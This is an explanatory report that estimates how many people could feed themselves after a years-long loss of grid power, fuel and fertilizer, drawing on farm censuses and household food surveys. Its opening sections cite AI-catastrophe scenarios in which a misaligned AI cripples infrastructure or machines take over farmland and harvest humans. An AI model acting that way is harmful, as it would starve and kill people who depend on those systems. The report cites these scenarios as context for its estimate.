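# How much of humanity could feed itself without industrial inputs or grid power

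## What it means to feed oneself without industry

Food self-sufficiency is the capacity of a household, a region or a country to produce the food it eats. For most of the history of farming, nearly everybody had to help produce food, because yields were low and the work was slow. In the twentieth century, tractors, synthetic fertilizer and pesticides, all made or run with fossil fuel, let a shrinking share of people feed a fast-growing population. Some of the world's roughly 8 billion people still grow, herd, catch or gather most of what they eat, often with little more than hand tools and rain. Most people depend at least partly on food that fertilizer plants, diesel engines, electric pumps and ports help to produce or deliver. No census records how many could keep eating if all of that stopped, so an estimate has to draw on farm surveys, population counts and crop models made for other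 purposes.

Interest in the number comes partly from the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). In some accounts of an AI catastrophe, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests, kills people by destroying the systems that bring them power, food and water. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a news explainer, includes a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure among the feared paths. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) lists AI with war, volcanoes and pandemics as a possible cause of a worldwide food shock. An attack on infrastructure would do the least harm to the people who use it least. When the grid fails, a family on the tenth floor of a tower in Jakarta loses nearly everything, while a farmer who plows with oxen and drinks from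 a spring loses much less.

Much of the public argument uses "doom" to mean both killing a great many people and killing everyone, as Axios points out. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat dependence on critical infrastructure as one route to catastrophe. They add that because people live scattered over the planet in very different circumstances, an argument for extinction must also explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also counted human dispersal among the obstacles to extinction. Whether survival would fail everywhere depends in good part on whether people could still get food and water from farms and wells.

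### The collapse assumed

This report considers an infrastructure collapse, meaning a worldwide loss, lasting years, of grid power and of the fuel, fertilizer and long-distance transport that depend on it. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) examines a similar scenario and names four events that could cause it: nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics; a severe solar storm; coordinated cyberattacks on many grids; and a pandemic deadly enough to keep power workers at home. The loss could last years because many large power transformers are custom-made, and manufacturers need 12 to 24 months to produce one even when they have electricity.

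The collapse ends the supply of industrial inputs, the factory-made goods that farmers, herders and fishers use to produce food: synthetic fertilizer, pesticide, hybrid seed, fuel, machines, pumps and veterinary drugs. People can still use what is already in tanks and warehouses until it runs out. They also keep their soil, rain, sunlight, hand tools, livestock, standing crops and knowledge of farming. Neighboring villages can still trade on foot or by cart. This report assumes less transport than Moersdorf and colleagues, who assume that enough keeps running for farmers to receive inputs and for food to reach the people who buy it.

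Other catastrophes would leave people less able to feed themselves than an infrastructure collapse would. A supervolcano that darkened the sky would ruin hand-hoed and mechanized fields alike. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which machines run the economy, solar panels earn more than crops, and panels and other machine infrastructure spread over the farmland until most of the remaining people starve. In another of its scenarios, AI systems harvest living things, including humans, for building material and fuel. Farming with oxen and hoes would not protect people in such scenarios, but self-sufficiency could make a difference in an infrastructure collapse, which is a milder case. Whether an AI system could cause that collapse is disputed, but the answer does not affect the estimate of who could eat afterwards.

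### Rural people, farmers and people who feed themselves

Discussions of resilience often fail to distinguish between living in the countryside, farming, growing most of one's own food, and being able to keep growing it when inputs stop.

The size of the world's rural population depends on how "rural" is defined. By national definitions, 42% of people, or about 3.4 billion, are rural and 58% are urban. *World Urbanization Prospects 2025*, from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, applies one definition to every country and puts 19% in rural areas, about 1.6 billion people, with 36% in towns and 45% in cities. Nearly 1.9 billion people therefore change category with the definition. Many of them live in Central and Southern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, in settlements that their governments classify as rural but that count as towns under the UN method. Some of these town dwellers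 surely farm, so the smaller rural figure is not a safer guide to who grows food.

In this report, a smallholder is a farmer who works less than 2 hectares (about five acres), unless a source defines the word differently. *Defining Small-Scale Food Producers to Monitor Target 2.3. of the 2030 Agenda* (Khalil, Conforti and colleagues, 2017) reviewed some 60 papers and websites for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and found no agreed definition. Of 122 countries in a table it reproduces, 71 set a limit on land size. Twenty-two of those set it at 2 hectares, and others anywhere from 1 hectare to more than 10. Statisticians often use land area because censuses already record it. Critics cited in the paper object that two dry hectares in sub-Saharan Africa yield far less than two good ones near the Black Sea, a difference that matters to a household living off its field. Small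 farms are also not the same as family farms, which can be as large as a thousand hectares of wheat that nobody could harvest without diesel. Families run more than 90% of the world's farms and hold about 75% of the farmland, whereas farms under 2 hectares are 84% of the total and hold about 12%.

Subsistence farmers grow food mainly for their own households, with little or no surplus to sell. Labor statistics use a looser category, from the International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization* (2013). A "subsistence foodstuff producer" is anyone of working age who, within about a month, spent at least an hour growing, fishing, hunting or gathering food mainly for the household's own use, without hired workers. The category excludes hobby gardeners but includes people who also have a paid job. It depends on the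 intended use of the food, regardless of whether there is enough of it. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Measuring Participation in Own Use Production*, farmers therefore have to predict, at the time of the census, how they will use their output.

The Sri Lankan newspaper Sunday Observer (2025) reported that the share of working-age people in this category ranges from under 5% to more than half among 35 countries with data. Surprisingly, Madagascar, a country of small rice farmers, is at the bottom of the range. The low figure presumably reflects how people there describe the purpose of their crop, or the wording of the survey question, and it would be a poor guide to who could eat after a collapse.

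A net food buyer is a household that buys more food than it sells over a year, even if it farms. Rural households commonly buy food. *Local and regional food production diversity*, a study of rural households in six African countries, reports that they produced 33% of their food by value and bought 59%. These shares probably understate the calories they grow, since people tend to grow the cheap staples and buy the oil and sugar, but the households still depend on bought food.

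Being able to keep growing food without industrial inputs is another matter. A household that fills its granary with wheat every year may depend on factory-made nitrogen and an electric well pump. A poorer household may harvest a third as much but lose almost nothing when fertilizer deliveries stop, because it never received any.

### The self-sufficiency ratio

A fraction puts these households on one scale:

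self-sufficiency ratio = (harvest − seed − feed − storage losses) ÷ yearly energy need

The harvest and the household's energy need are both measured in kilocalories (kcal). The harvest includes food that the household now sells, since it could keep that food in a collapse, but not cotton or coffee. *Climate smart agriculture, farm household typologies and food security*, a study of farms in eastern India, gives a usable rule for the energy need: 2,500 kcal a day for a man, 0.9 of that for a woman, 0.7 for a child between six and 15, and 0.4 for a younger child. These figures may be low for somebody who hoes all day.

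A hypothetical family consists of a man, a woman, a ten-year-old and a four-year-old. Their calorie-need weights add up to 3, so they need 3 × 2,500 × 365, or about 2.74 million kcal a year. Maize holds roughly 3,500 kcal per kilogram, so they need about 780 kg of it. The family harvests 1,000 kg, keeps 20 kg for seed, feeds 30 kg to the chickens, and loses 150 kg in storage to insects, rats and mold. The remaining 800 kg provides 2.8 million kcal, which is barely enough, at 1.02 times the family's need.

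If the harvest is a quarter smaller and storage losses stay at 15%, about 590 kg remain, the ratio is 0.75, and the food lasts nine months. The ratio falls slightly faster than the harvest because the amounts needed for seed and feed stay the same.

FAO uses a ratio of the same name for whole countries. *Food security and food self-sufficiency around the world* defines it as production divided by domestic supply, which is production plus imports minus exports, adjusted for changes in stocks. Domestic supply measures what a country uses rather than what its people need, so a hungry country that neither imports nor exports would score 100%. A country can also score 100% even if many of its households grow no food.

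*Agricultural diversification as an important strategy for achieving food security in Africa* (Waha, van Wijk and colleagues, 2018) gives a measure much closer to the household ratio, for 28,361 farm households in 18 African countries. Only 12% to 27% of households met their energy needs from food they produced and kept. When food that households could buy with their earnings was included, 55% of the least diverse farms and 75% of the more diverse ones met their needs. The lower range is not a forecast for a collapse. It is too pessimistic in that families could eat the maize they now sell, but too optimistic in that the harvests came from fields that received whatever fertilizer and bought seed the farmers could afford.

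People also need vitamins. In two municipalities in the highlands of Oaxaca, Mexico, *The importance of the traditional milpa in food security and nutritional self-sufficiency* found that no type of household grew enough vitamin A and C. In northern Ghana, about 60% of farm households could meet their maize and groundnut needs from their own fields, but none could meet their vegetable needs, according to *Food and nutrient gaps in rural Northern Ghana*. The ratio deliberately leaves out vitamins because, although a shortage of them sickens people and can kill them, a large shortage of calories generally kills sooner.

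### Four tests

A population can feed itself through an infrastructure collapse only if it passes all of these:

1. It has enough food of its own, meaning a ratio of at least 1 with nothing bought. For herders, fishers and foragers, milk, meat, catch and wild plants take the place of the harvest.
2. Its yields hold without industrial inputs. They may fall, but the ratio has to stay at 1 or above with the harvest that people can get by hand, with animals, manure and saved seed.
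3. It has water without pumps on the grid, for drinking, for animals and, where rain is not enough, for the fields. Power and water tend to fail together: *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) describes an island that had regained less than 20% of its electricity a month after a disaster, with communities short of both.
4. It can cook and process its staples. Dry maize or wheat is hardly food until somebody has ground or boiled it, and that takes a mill or a mortar, and fuel.

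The third and fourth tests are partly about time. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians classes fetching water, gathering firewood and processing food for storage as production, just like farming, and every extra hour spent on these tasks is an hour not spent farming.

Multiplying the four pass rates would not reliably give the final share, because the tests are not independent. If half of a population passes one test and half passes another, the share that passes both could be anything from zero to one half. Farms that have never used fertilizer probably tend to draw water by hand and cook on wood, which raises the overlap, but they also tend to have small harvests, which lowers it.

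### Why one good harvest is not enough

A household could pass every test in the first autumn but fail in the second, so Moersdorf and colleagues split their scenario into two phases. In the first year, irrigation that needs powered pumps stops, but machines keep running because estimated diesel stocks (147 million tonnes of oil equivalent) exceed the oil products agriculture uses in a year (111 million tonnes). Fertilizer is much scarcer, since the surplus from a year's production is only about a tenth of normal use. From the second year on, there is no fuel, synthetic fertilizer or pesticide, and the only fertilizer is manure from draft cattle.

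In their model, which they fitted to yields around 2010, wheat yields fall by 37% in the first phase, while tractors still run, and by 48% in the second, once the fuel is gone. Maize losses rise from 30% to 48%, and rice losses only from 32% to 35%. Soybeans fix their own nitrogen from the air, so they lose just 15% in the first phase, but they lose 42% in the second. The average loss in Africa is about 26% and changes little between the phases, because farmers there use fewer inputs to begin with. The model leaves out improved crop varieties for lack of data, which the researchers expect makes the losses too small. It also reproduced low yields poorly, and most smallholders have low yields.

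Bad weather would reduce harvests further. Suppose the invented family loses a quarter of its harvest for lack of inputs, which is close to the African average, and a dry year then destroys a quarter of what is left. Its ratio drops to about 0.55, or six and a half months of food. Today such a family would sell a goat, find day work, or buy grain from a district where it had rained. In a collapse, grain from far away would not arrive, and the neighbors would have had the same dry year. An average ratio of 1 is therefore not enough for long-term survival; a household needs a surplus in good years and a way to store it so that it stays edible into the bad ones. Without that, the last grain in the house would be next year's seed, and this family's 20 kg would feed it for only nine days.

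## How many small farms there are and how many people live on them

Smallholders are probably the largest group of people who could feed themselves in an infrastructure collapse, so an estimate has to start with their number. No one has counted them individually, so researchers multiply the number of farms by an assumed number of people on each. Both figures are unreliable, and governments often count farms no more than once a decade.

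### Counting the farms

FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* gives the most recent worldwide count, just over 571 million farms. About 85% are smaller than 2 hectares, and together they occupy only 9% of farmland, including pasture. Farms larger than 1,000 hectares make up 0.1% of the total and hold about half the land. The data cover roughly 2.9 billion hectares, so the nearly 500 million small farms average about half a hectare each. The family of four in the earlier worked example needed to harvest 1,000 kg of maize to reach a self-sufficiency ratio of just over 1. To do that on half a hectare, they would have to plant all of it in maize and harvest 2 tonnes per hectare.

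FAO's researchers took the latest agricultural census or household survey from each of 131 countries and territories, dated 2006 to 2023. They projected each country's total number of farms to 2025 using drivers such as income, available land and population change. They lacked the data to project how farms divide by size, so the 85% and the 9% apply to the census years rather than 2025. Census offices also use different size classes, so the researchers fitted a curve to each country's published table and used it to estimate the number of farms below 2 hectares.

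| Region | Share of farms, 2025 | Farms (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 29.4% | 168 |
| China | 26.2% | 150 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (27 countries) | 15.5% | 89 |
| Rest of Eastern and South-eastern Asia | 10.6% | 61 |
| Rest of Southern Asia | 7.7% | 44 |
| Europe and Central Asia | about 6% | 34 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | about 3% | 17 |

India and China have more than half of the farms between them, and the Chinese figure rests heavily on the projection. China's last census, in 2016, found 209.5 million farms. FAO projects 149.5 million for 2025, a drop of 60 million that no newer census has confirmed. In Nigeria, a national sample census found 40.2 million farms in 2022, but the projection for 2025 is 17.4 million. The difference is larger than the number of farms in all of Latin America and the Caribbean. Farm numbers do not halve in three years, so either the two figures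 count different things or one of them is badly wrong.

The world total is probably too low. The list of 131 omits the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Madagascar, Sudan and Afghanistan, where a great many people farm. Researchers who covered more countries found more farms. Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini (2021), in *Which farms feed the world and has farmland become more concentrated?*, counted at least 608 million in 179 countries and territories, though some of the censuses they used were decades old. Greyling and Pardey, in *Shifting Ground*, estimate 668 million for 2020. Erenstein, Chamberlin and Sonder, in *Farms worldwide* (2021), estimate 656 million for the same year. They divided each country's rural population in 2020 by the number of rural people per farm at its last census. For 30 countries and territories without a census, they used a neighbor's ratio. This gives 111 million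 farms in sub-Saharan Africa, against FAO's 89 million. Some of the difference between the world totals may be real, since China has been losing farms quickly, but the missing countries surely account for much of it.

### From farms to people

The usual conversion takes two steps:

571 million farms × 0.85 ≈ 485 million small farms

485 million × 4 to 5 people ≈ 1.9 to 2.4 billion people

Household size is the weakest part of this estimate. Erenstein and colleagues do not report it, but they put the world's rural population in 2020 at 3.41 billion, or 5.2 people for each of their 656 million farms. Many rural families do not farm, so the average farm household should be smaller than that, and 4 to 5 people is plausible for the world as a whole.

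The figure of four or five people per farm does not hold everywhere. The same tables give about 6.5 rural people per farm in South Asia and 6.1 in sub-Saharan Africa, but only 3.7 in East Asia and the Pacific. China had 16% of the world's rural people and 190 million farms, which makes 2.9 people per farm even if every rural family had land.

Nearly all Chinese farms are small, and their average size is 0.6 hectares. At three people per farm, about 450 million people live on the 150 million Chinese farms in FAO's count. At four to five people per farm, another 1.3 to 1.7 billion live on the other 335 million small farms, which brings the total to 1.8 to 2.1 billion. Applying FAO's 85% share of small farms to the larger farm count from Erenstein and colleagues gives 2.0 to 2.4 billion by the same method. A fair range is therefore 1.8 to 2.4 billion people, or roughly a quarter of humanity.

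An older estimate puts two-thirds of the developing world's 3 billion rural people, or 2 billion, on small farms. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, has given a similar figure of almost 2 billion people on some 500 million small farms, or about four per farm. Both figures fit the range well, but their agreement is not very strong evidence because the older estimates presumably also multiplied census counts by a guess at household size.

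*A new estimate for global and country-level employment in agrifood systems* gives a much larger number, 3.78 billion, by starting from workers instead of farms and counting everyone in their households. In 2021 about 1.29 billion people worked in agrifood systems, which cover everything from plowing to selling groceries. Of these, 868 million worked in agriculture and 418 million outside it. The 3.78 billion includes truckers who haul milk, wage workers on sugar plantations, and their families. These families live from the food trade, but they have no harvest of their own and would be among the first to suffer if the trade stopped.

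There are about 2.9 people in these households for each worker. At that ratio, the 868 million agricultural workers would belong to households with 2.5 billion members. This estimate is rough, because one household can contain both a farmer and a truck driver. As expected, it is somewhat higher than the number of people on small farms, because it also includes hired workers and families on larger farms.

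### How much food small farms grow

Published estimates of small farms' share of the world's food range from 16% to 80%. If the highest estimate were right, most food would come from farms of about half a hectare, and losing large mechanized farms would matter much less.

Our World in Data's *Smallholders produce one-third of the world's food* (2021) traces how the claim that small farms produce 70% or 80% of the world's food spread. In 2009 ETC Group, an environmental campaign organization, wrote that peasants feed at least 70% of the world's population. UN reports turned this into a statement about production, and others repeated it. Many writers also confused small farms with family farms, which can be any size and grow about 80% of the world's food by value. Small farms would produce 70% or 80% only if they included every farm up to 100 or even 200 hectares.

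Two groups of researchers, using different methods, estimated that small farms produce about a third of the world's food. Ricciardi, Ramankutty and colleagues (2018), in *How much of the world's food do smallholders produce?*, collected harvest or area figures by farm size for 154 crops in 55 countries. They estimated that farms under 2 hectares grow 28% to 31% of crop calories. Their share of the calories that people eat is slightly higher, at 30% to 34%, because small farms send less of their harvest to livestock and biofuel plants.

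Lowder and colleagues estimated that small farms produce roughly 35% of the food, by value, in 112 countries. Most countries had no harvest data by farm size, so they multiplied small farms' share of each country's farmland by the value of its food production and added up the results. This method assumes that a hectare produces the same value on a farm of any size. In Brazil, Colombia, Cambodia and the United States, where they could check, small farms' share of harvested area was close to their share of crop value. Small farms' estimated share of food production varies widely by country, from 80% in China to 47% in India and 1% in Brazil.

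Both results are near a third partly by coincidence, since one is measured in calories and leaves out China, while the other is in dollars and depends heavily on China.

ETC Group's *Small-Scale Farmers and Peasants Still Feed the World* answers both studies. According to ETC Group, the 70% was an estimate of how many people get their food mainly from a "peasant food web" that includes fishers, herders, hunters and city gardeners as well as farmers, not a share of production. In the 2009 version, small farmers supplied 50% of the food and the other sources 20%. ETC Group also objects to the 2-hectare limit, since Ricciardi's data give 44% to 48% for farms under 5 hectares. It also notes that 31 of the 55 countries are European, while China and nearly all of South-east Asia are missing. With a sample that leaned toward poorer countries, Ricciardi's method would have given 76% for farms under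 5 hectares.

The objection about the sample is a good one, because Ricciardi and colleagues themselves describe it as a convenience sample of the countries for which they could get figures. Production statistics also can't be used to refute a claim about who eats what. But the 70% has little direct evidence behind it, and it would be a poor guide to an infrastructure collapse even if correct. A family in Lagos that buys yams from small farms upcountry could well count as part of the peasant food web, but it would go hungry once the trucks stopped.

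Knowledge4Policy's *Small farms contribute a third of the food consumed in high-income nations* (2026) summarizes a later study that traced food to the people who eat it, combining production by farm size with trade data for 198 countries. On average, farms of up to 20 hectares, ten times the usual limit for a small farm, supply 31.1% of the food that people eat in the rich countries of the OECD and 44.2% elsewhere. FAO, drawing on the same research, adds that farms of 2 hectares or less supply a smaller share of what people eat than of what farmers grow in South-eastern Asia, Southern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, the regions with the most small farms. Imported grain and oil crops from much larger farms make up the difference.

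### The fall to 16%

In its 2025 report, FAO lowered the estimated share of food grown on small farms again. Farms under 2 hectares grow 16% of the energy in crops, 12% of the protein and 9% of the fat. Farms of 2 to 50 hectares grow about a quarter of the energy, and farms above 50 hectares about 60%. In 2021, FAO had put the small farms' share at about 35% in *Small family farmers produce a third of the world's food*.

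Part of the fall comes from a change in what FAO measured. The 35% was a share of value, while the new analysis counts calories. A dollar's worth of tomatoes contains far fewer calories than a dollar's worth of wheat, and large farms dominate energy-rich sugar and oil crops. The new analysis also includes the 18.5% of crop calories that go to livestock in the countries covered.

These changes explain little of the difference from Ricciardi and colleagues, who also measured crop calories but found a share for small farms nearly twice as large. Differences in data and method matter more. FAO used censuses and surveys from 77 countries that measured production directly. Ricciardi and colleagues often had to fill gaps by multiplying the land in each size class by the national average yield, which assumes that small farms produce as much per hectare as large ones. FAO's researchers say that better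 coverage of Africa and Asia and better methods both reduce the estimated share, but they don't say how much each contributes. It is a little surprising that adding countries with many small farms would lower the estimate.

The 77 countries contain about 850 million hectares of cropland, or 54% of the world's, so the 16% figure does not describe the whole world. According to a table in the report's annex, the missing countries include China, Indonesia, Bangladesh, the Philippines, Thailand, Myanmar and Egypt, as well as several countries with very large farms, such as Russia, Canada, Australia and Argentina. China was also missing from the 2018 set of 55 countries, so its absence cannot explain the fall from about 30% to 16%.

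A rough calculation gives an idea of how much China would change it. In the 2016 census China had 209.5 million farms of 0.6 hectares on average, or about 126 million hectares. Lowder and colleagues attribute 80% of Chinese food production to small farms. If a hectare in China yields as many calories as one in the 77 countries, then with China included the small farms' share is

(0.16 × 850 + 0.80 × 126) ÷ (850 + 126) ≈ 0.24

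Many Chinese fields bear two crops a year. If a Chinese hectare yields twice as many calories, the share rises to about 31%. Indonesia and Bangladesh would presumably raise it further, and Russia and Canada would lower it. The true share is probably closer to a quarter than to a sixth.

About a quarter of humanity lives on these farms, so smallholders seem to grow roughly as many crop calories per person as the world does on average. That is more than a person eats, because much of the world's harvest goes to livestock and biofuel. Small farms may therefore grow enough, on average, to feed the people who live on them, at least with today's inputs. The average doesn't show how the harvest is divided between families with 2 hectares and families with 0.2, or how much of it they sell.

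### Where the farm count misleads

Farm censuses count farms, so they leave out rural people who have none. Landless laborers work other people's fields for wages and buy their food. FAO's *Land at the Crossroads of Global Challenges*, the opening chapter of the 2025 report, puts employment in agriculture at 892 million people in 2022, but that includes farmers who own their land. In an infrastructure collapse, laborers would eat only if farmers gave them grain for their work. Some farmers probably would, because labor becomes more valuable when tractors stop, but farms that barely feed their own families would have no grain to spare.

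Labor statistics can miss part-time farmers because they usually record only a person's main job in the past seven days. A bricklayer whose family also grows maize is counted as a bricklayer. *Estimating global and country-level employment in agrifood systems* (2023) found 24% more people engaged in agrifood work in household surveys than in these statistics. Global Issues' *Livelihoods of Almost Half the World's Population Depend on Agrifood Systems* (2023) gives three reasons for the gap: poor people often hold several jobs, much farm work is seasonal, and many families grow food for themselves alongside another occupation.

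A farm census errs the other way by counting the bricklayer's field the same as a farm that supports a whole family. *Land, livelihoods and poverty* (De la O Campos, Admasu and Davis, 2025) covers farm households in 37 countries and finds that in sub-Saharan Africa, larger farms tend to specialize in farm income. Households with very little land more often need another source of income. So the 485 million small farms are households with some land, but only some of these households live mainly from it.

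Russia is the extreme case. Its census counted 23.8 million farms averaging 19.9 hectares, but half of them cover about a tenth of a hectare or less. Most of these must be household plots, family gardens kept by people who also have a job or a pension. FAO's projection for 2025 still includes 17 million Russian farms. At four to five people per farm, 68 to 85 million people would live on them, about half of the country's population.

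Some small farms grow little that people can live on. Farms under 5 hectares produce almost half of the world's stimulants, spices and aromatic crops, including coffee, tea, cocoa and vanilla. In northeastern Madagascar, vanilla has raised the incomes of many small farmers. A family with half a hectare of coffee or cotton counts as a smallholder household, but its self-sufficiency ratio is close to zero. After a collapse, it would be better off than a landless laborer, but it would have to clear the field, find seed and find other food until the first grain harvest.

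The 2-hectare limit also excludes people who might do rather well without industrial inputs. Dry land yields little, so farmers in the Sahel, the belt of grassland south of the Sahara, need more of it. The median farm has 2.4 hectares in Senegal, 2.5 in Burkina Faso and 3.5 in Mali, so more than half of the farms in these countries are too large to count as small. Many of the families on them grow millet with hoes and oxen and buy few industrial inputs. Worldwide, about 14% of farms, or some 80 million, have between 2 and 50 hectares. At the same household size, 320 to 400 million people live on them, though these include European grain growers who could not farm without diesel.

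Lowder and colleagues note that agricultural censuses generally leave out communal land and include fishing or forestry only where the same household also raises crops or animals. The censuses therefore miss fishers who raise neither, as well as much of the open range where herders graze their animals.

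## How much of their food small farmers grow and how much they buy

The roughly 2 billion people on small farms would be fairly safe in an infrastructure collapse if they all lived off their own harvests, but many also buy food. In sub-Saharan Africa, rural households buy more than half of their food by value, including a good deal of grain. That share reflects what they do while markets are open. How well they could feed themselves if markets shut depends on how much they harvest, when they sell it and how much land they have.

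### What household surveys found

*The importance and determinants of purchases in rural food consumption in Africa* (Dzanku, Liverpool-Tasie and Reardon, 2024) combines national surveys from Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda, most of them from 2010 to 2020. The surveys include nearly 65,000 observations of rural households but far fewer separate households, because survey teams returned to many of them two to five times. The paper calculates bought food as a share of the value of everything a household ate, with homegrown food valued at local market prices.

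Purchases made up 58% of food by value, ranging from 39% in Ethiopia to 72% in Nigeria. The share was 70% in Niger, one of the poorest countries in the group, probably because farming conditions there are so bad. People bought 79% of their cooking oil, 74% of their fruit and vegetables, and 51% of their cereals. Families still grew most of their grain in Ethiopia and Malawi, but the share they bought was rising quickly. It rose from 20% to 32% in rural Ethiopia between 2012 and 2019, and from 28% to 44% in Malawi between 2011 and 2019.

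*Analysis of food demand and supply across the rural–urban continuum* (Dolislager, Holleman and colleagues, 2023), a background paper for the UN's yearly report on world hunger, reports similar results for 11 African countries. Rural households bought 56% of their food by value. They grew 37% in the countries with larger food budgets and 33% in the others, and the rest came as gifts or payment in kind. Poor rural households grew slightly more, 36% to 40%. The two studies share some surveys, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

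Dolislager and colleagues also sorted households by travel time to the nearest town. The share of food that households bought generally fell with distance, to 38% in parts of Malawi more than two hours from any town. In Mali, Nigeria, Benin and Togo, however, it rose again in the remotest areas. Only Mali's remotest group, with 562 households, was large enough to take seriously; Nigeria's had 38, Togo's 24 and Benin's 12. If the rise is real, isolation is not a sign of self-sufficiency.

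Studies that count calories show more homegrown food. *Rural food security, subsistence agriculture, and seasonality* (Sibhatu and Qaim, 2017) used a survey of 10,322 rural Ethiopian households, with interviews in every month from July 2010 to June 2011. Over the year, households produced 58% of their calories themselves and bought the other 42%. The homegrown share was highest in December, after the main harvest, at 65%, and fell to 44% in June.

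*Pollinator-dependent crops significantly contribute to diets and reduce household nutrient deficiencies* (Mulungu, Tekelewold and colleagues, 2023) gives much higher figures for Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania, but the figures in its text and table don't match. According to the text, households grow 86% of their calories in Ethiopia and more than 90% in the other three countries. According to the table, they grow 90% in Ethiopia and 79% to 82% in the others.

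| Source | Households | Measure | Bought | Grown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dzanku and colleagues | Rural, 7 countries | Value | 58% | Up to 42%, including gifts |
| Dolislager and colleagues | Rural, 11 countries | Value | 56% | 33–37% |
| Sibhatu and Qaim | Rural Ethiopia | Calories | 42% | 58% |
| Mulungu and colleagues (table) | Mostly rural, 4 countries | Calories | 10–21% | 79–90% |

### Why the figures differ

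The estimates differ partly because some studies measure food by value and others by calories. Suppose a family eats 60 kg of its own maize in a month, worth $12, and spends another $12 on dried fish, onions, tea and salt. It buys 50% of its food by value. The maize contains about 210,000 kcal and the purchased food perhaps 10,000, so the family buys about 5% of its calories.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the order is reversed in Ethiopia. Dzanku and colleagues found that rural Ethiopians bought 33% of their food by value in 2012, less than the 42% of calories that Sibhatu and Qaim found a year or so earlier. The two teams used different surveys, and such surveys vary a great deal. *Harmonized food consumption dataset by food category and acquisition source* (Nnaji, Alia and colleagues, 2026) combines 36 surveys from 16 African countries and describes how they differ. Some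 interviewers ask about the past seven days and others about the past 30, and the list of foods changes between countries and even between rounds in one country. The list matters because rural Ethiopians buy all of their sugar, oil, spices and drinks, so a questionnaire that covers these foods thoroughly will record more purchases than one that concentrates on grain.

The share of food that households appear to buy also depends on which households researchers count. Nnaji and colleagues include townspeople, and households in their data buy 75% of their food by value and grow 20%. Even surveys limited to rural areas include teachers, shopkeepers and landless laborers. In Uganda, rural households that got an above-average share of their income from outside farming bought 61% of their food, while the others bought 38%.

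The share of food that families buy also varies by season. In the better farming areas of Malawi, it rose from 44% in the harvest season to 63% in the lean season, when stores run low before the next harvest. In Nigeria's better farming areas, it rose only from 73% to 76%. *Seasonal variability of women's dietary diversity and food supply* (Lourme-Ruiz, Koffi and colleagues, 2022) tracked the diets of 300 farm women in western Burkina Faso every month for a year. In October, 62% of the food items the women had eaten the day before came from their own farms, compared with 34% in April. A survey done only in October would have made these families look much more self-reliant than they are.

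Even allowing for these reasons, the figures from Mulungu and colleagues are hard to accept. They used surveys from the same World Bank program as Dzanku and colleagues, in countries that both teams studied. Their table shows Nigerian households growing 79% of their calories, yet Dzanku and colleagues found that rural Nigerians buy 68% of their cereals and 58% of their roots and tubers by value. These foods provide most of the calories in such a diet, and value and calorie shares should be fairly close within a single food group. Mulungu and colleagues, who were interested in crops and pollination, may have left out many bought foods. The Ethiopian figure of 58% is a better guide to calories, though only for Ethiopia.

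### What the purchased share gets wrong

If a family sells crops that it could eat, its food purchases overstate how much it depends on the market. A household may sell maize in December to pay school fees and buy maize in June. Sibhatu and Qaim had unusual data because interviewers asked which income had paid for each food. Rural Ethiopians got 58% of their calories from their own farms, bought 20% with money from the farm and bought 22% with money from work off the farm. If all of the farm money came from food crops, and if a kilogram sold paid for about as many calories as it contained, these households could have got 58% + 20% = 78% of their calories from their own farms by eating the crops they sold. The true figure must be lower, since part of the money came from coffee and other crops that nobody can live on.

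Families also buy food for convenience or pleasure. Women with paid work, for example, buy processed food to save time at home. They could go back to pounding their own grain, but it would take several hours.

The purchased share can also make a household look safer than it is. It measures bought food against what people eat rather than what they need, so a hungry family that eats only its own poor harvest has a purchased share of zero. Some purchases are small in value but hard to replace. Rural households in Tanzania, Uganda, Malawi and Niger buy 96% or 97% of their cooking oil, and households nearly everywhere buy their salt. A yearly average also hides the months when a family's stored food has run out. A family that buys 42% of its calories could get through the loss of its market if it could spread its own food evenly over the year, but most of the buying happens in the lean season,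 when it has little of its own food left.

### How many farms grow enough

The self-sufficiency ratio avoids most of these problems because it compares the whole harvest, including the part for sale, with the household's energy need. *Small farms and development in sub-Saharan Africa* (Giller, Delaune and colleagues, 2021) calculates a very similar ratio for 873 farm households at six sites. It converts everything each farm produced into calories and compares the total with the same standard of 2,500 kcal a day for an adult man. The last column below converts the median household's production into months of food at full rations.

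| Site | Median land cultivated (hectares) | Households producing enough | Median household's food lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern highlands, Ethiopia | 0.5 | 22% | 3.4 months |
| Usambara Mountains, Tanzania | 0.8 | 18% | 4.2 months |
| South-west Uganda | 1.6 | 51% | 12.7 months |
| Upper East region, Ghana | 1.6 | 11% | 3.9 months |
| Cotton area, southern Mali | 10 | 97% | 30 months |
| Lilongwe plain, Malawi | 0.4 | 25% | 5.5 months |

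At the three sites where the median farm was below 1 hectare, 75% to 82% of households did not produce enough food. Within each site, the households that produced enough had more land than those that didn't. But the amount of land a household needs varies from place to place. Farms in south-west Uganda and northern Ghana have the same median size and nearly the same household size, yet half of the Ugandan households produce enough, compared with about a tenth of the Ghanaian ones. The Ugandan farmers have better soil, a staple banana crop and enough rain for two growing seasons a year. The Malian farms look very large because researchers there counted everyone in a compound, the equivalent of about 12 adults, as one household. Even so, they have more than twice as much land per adult as the Ugandan farms.

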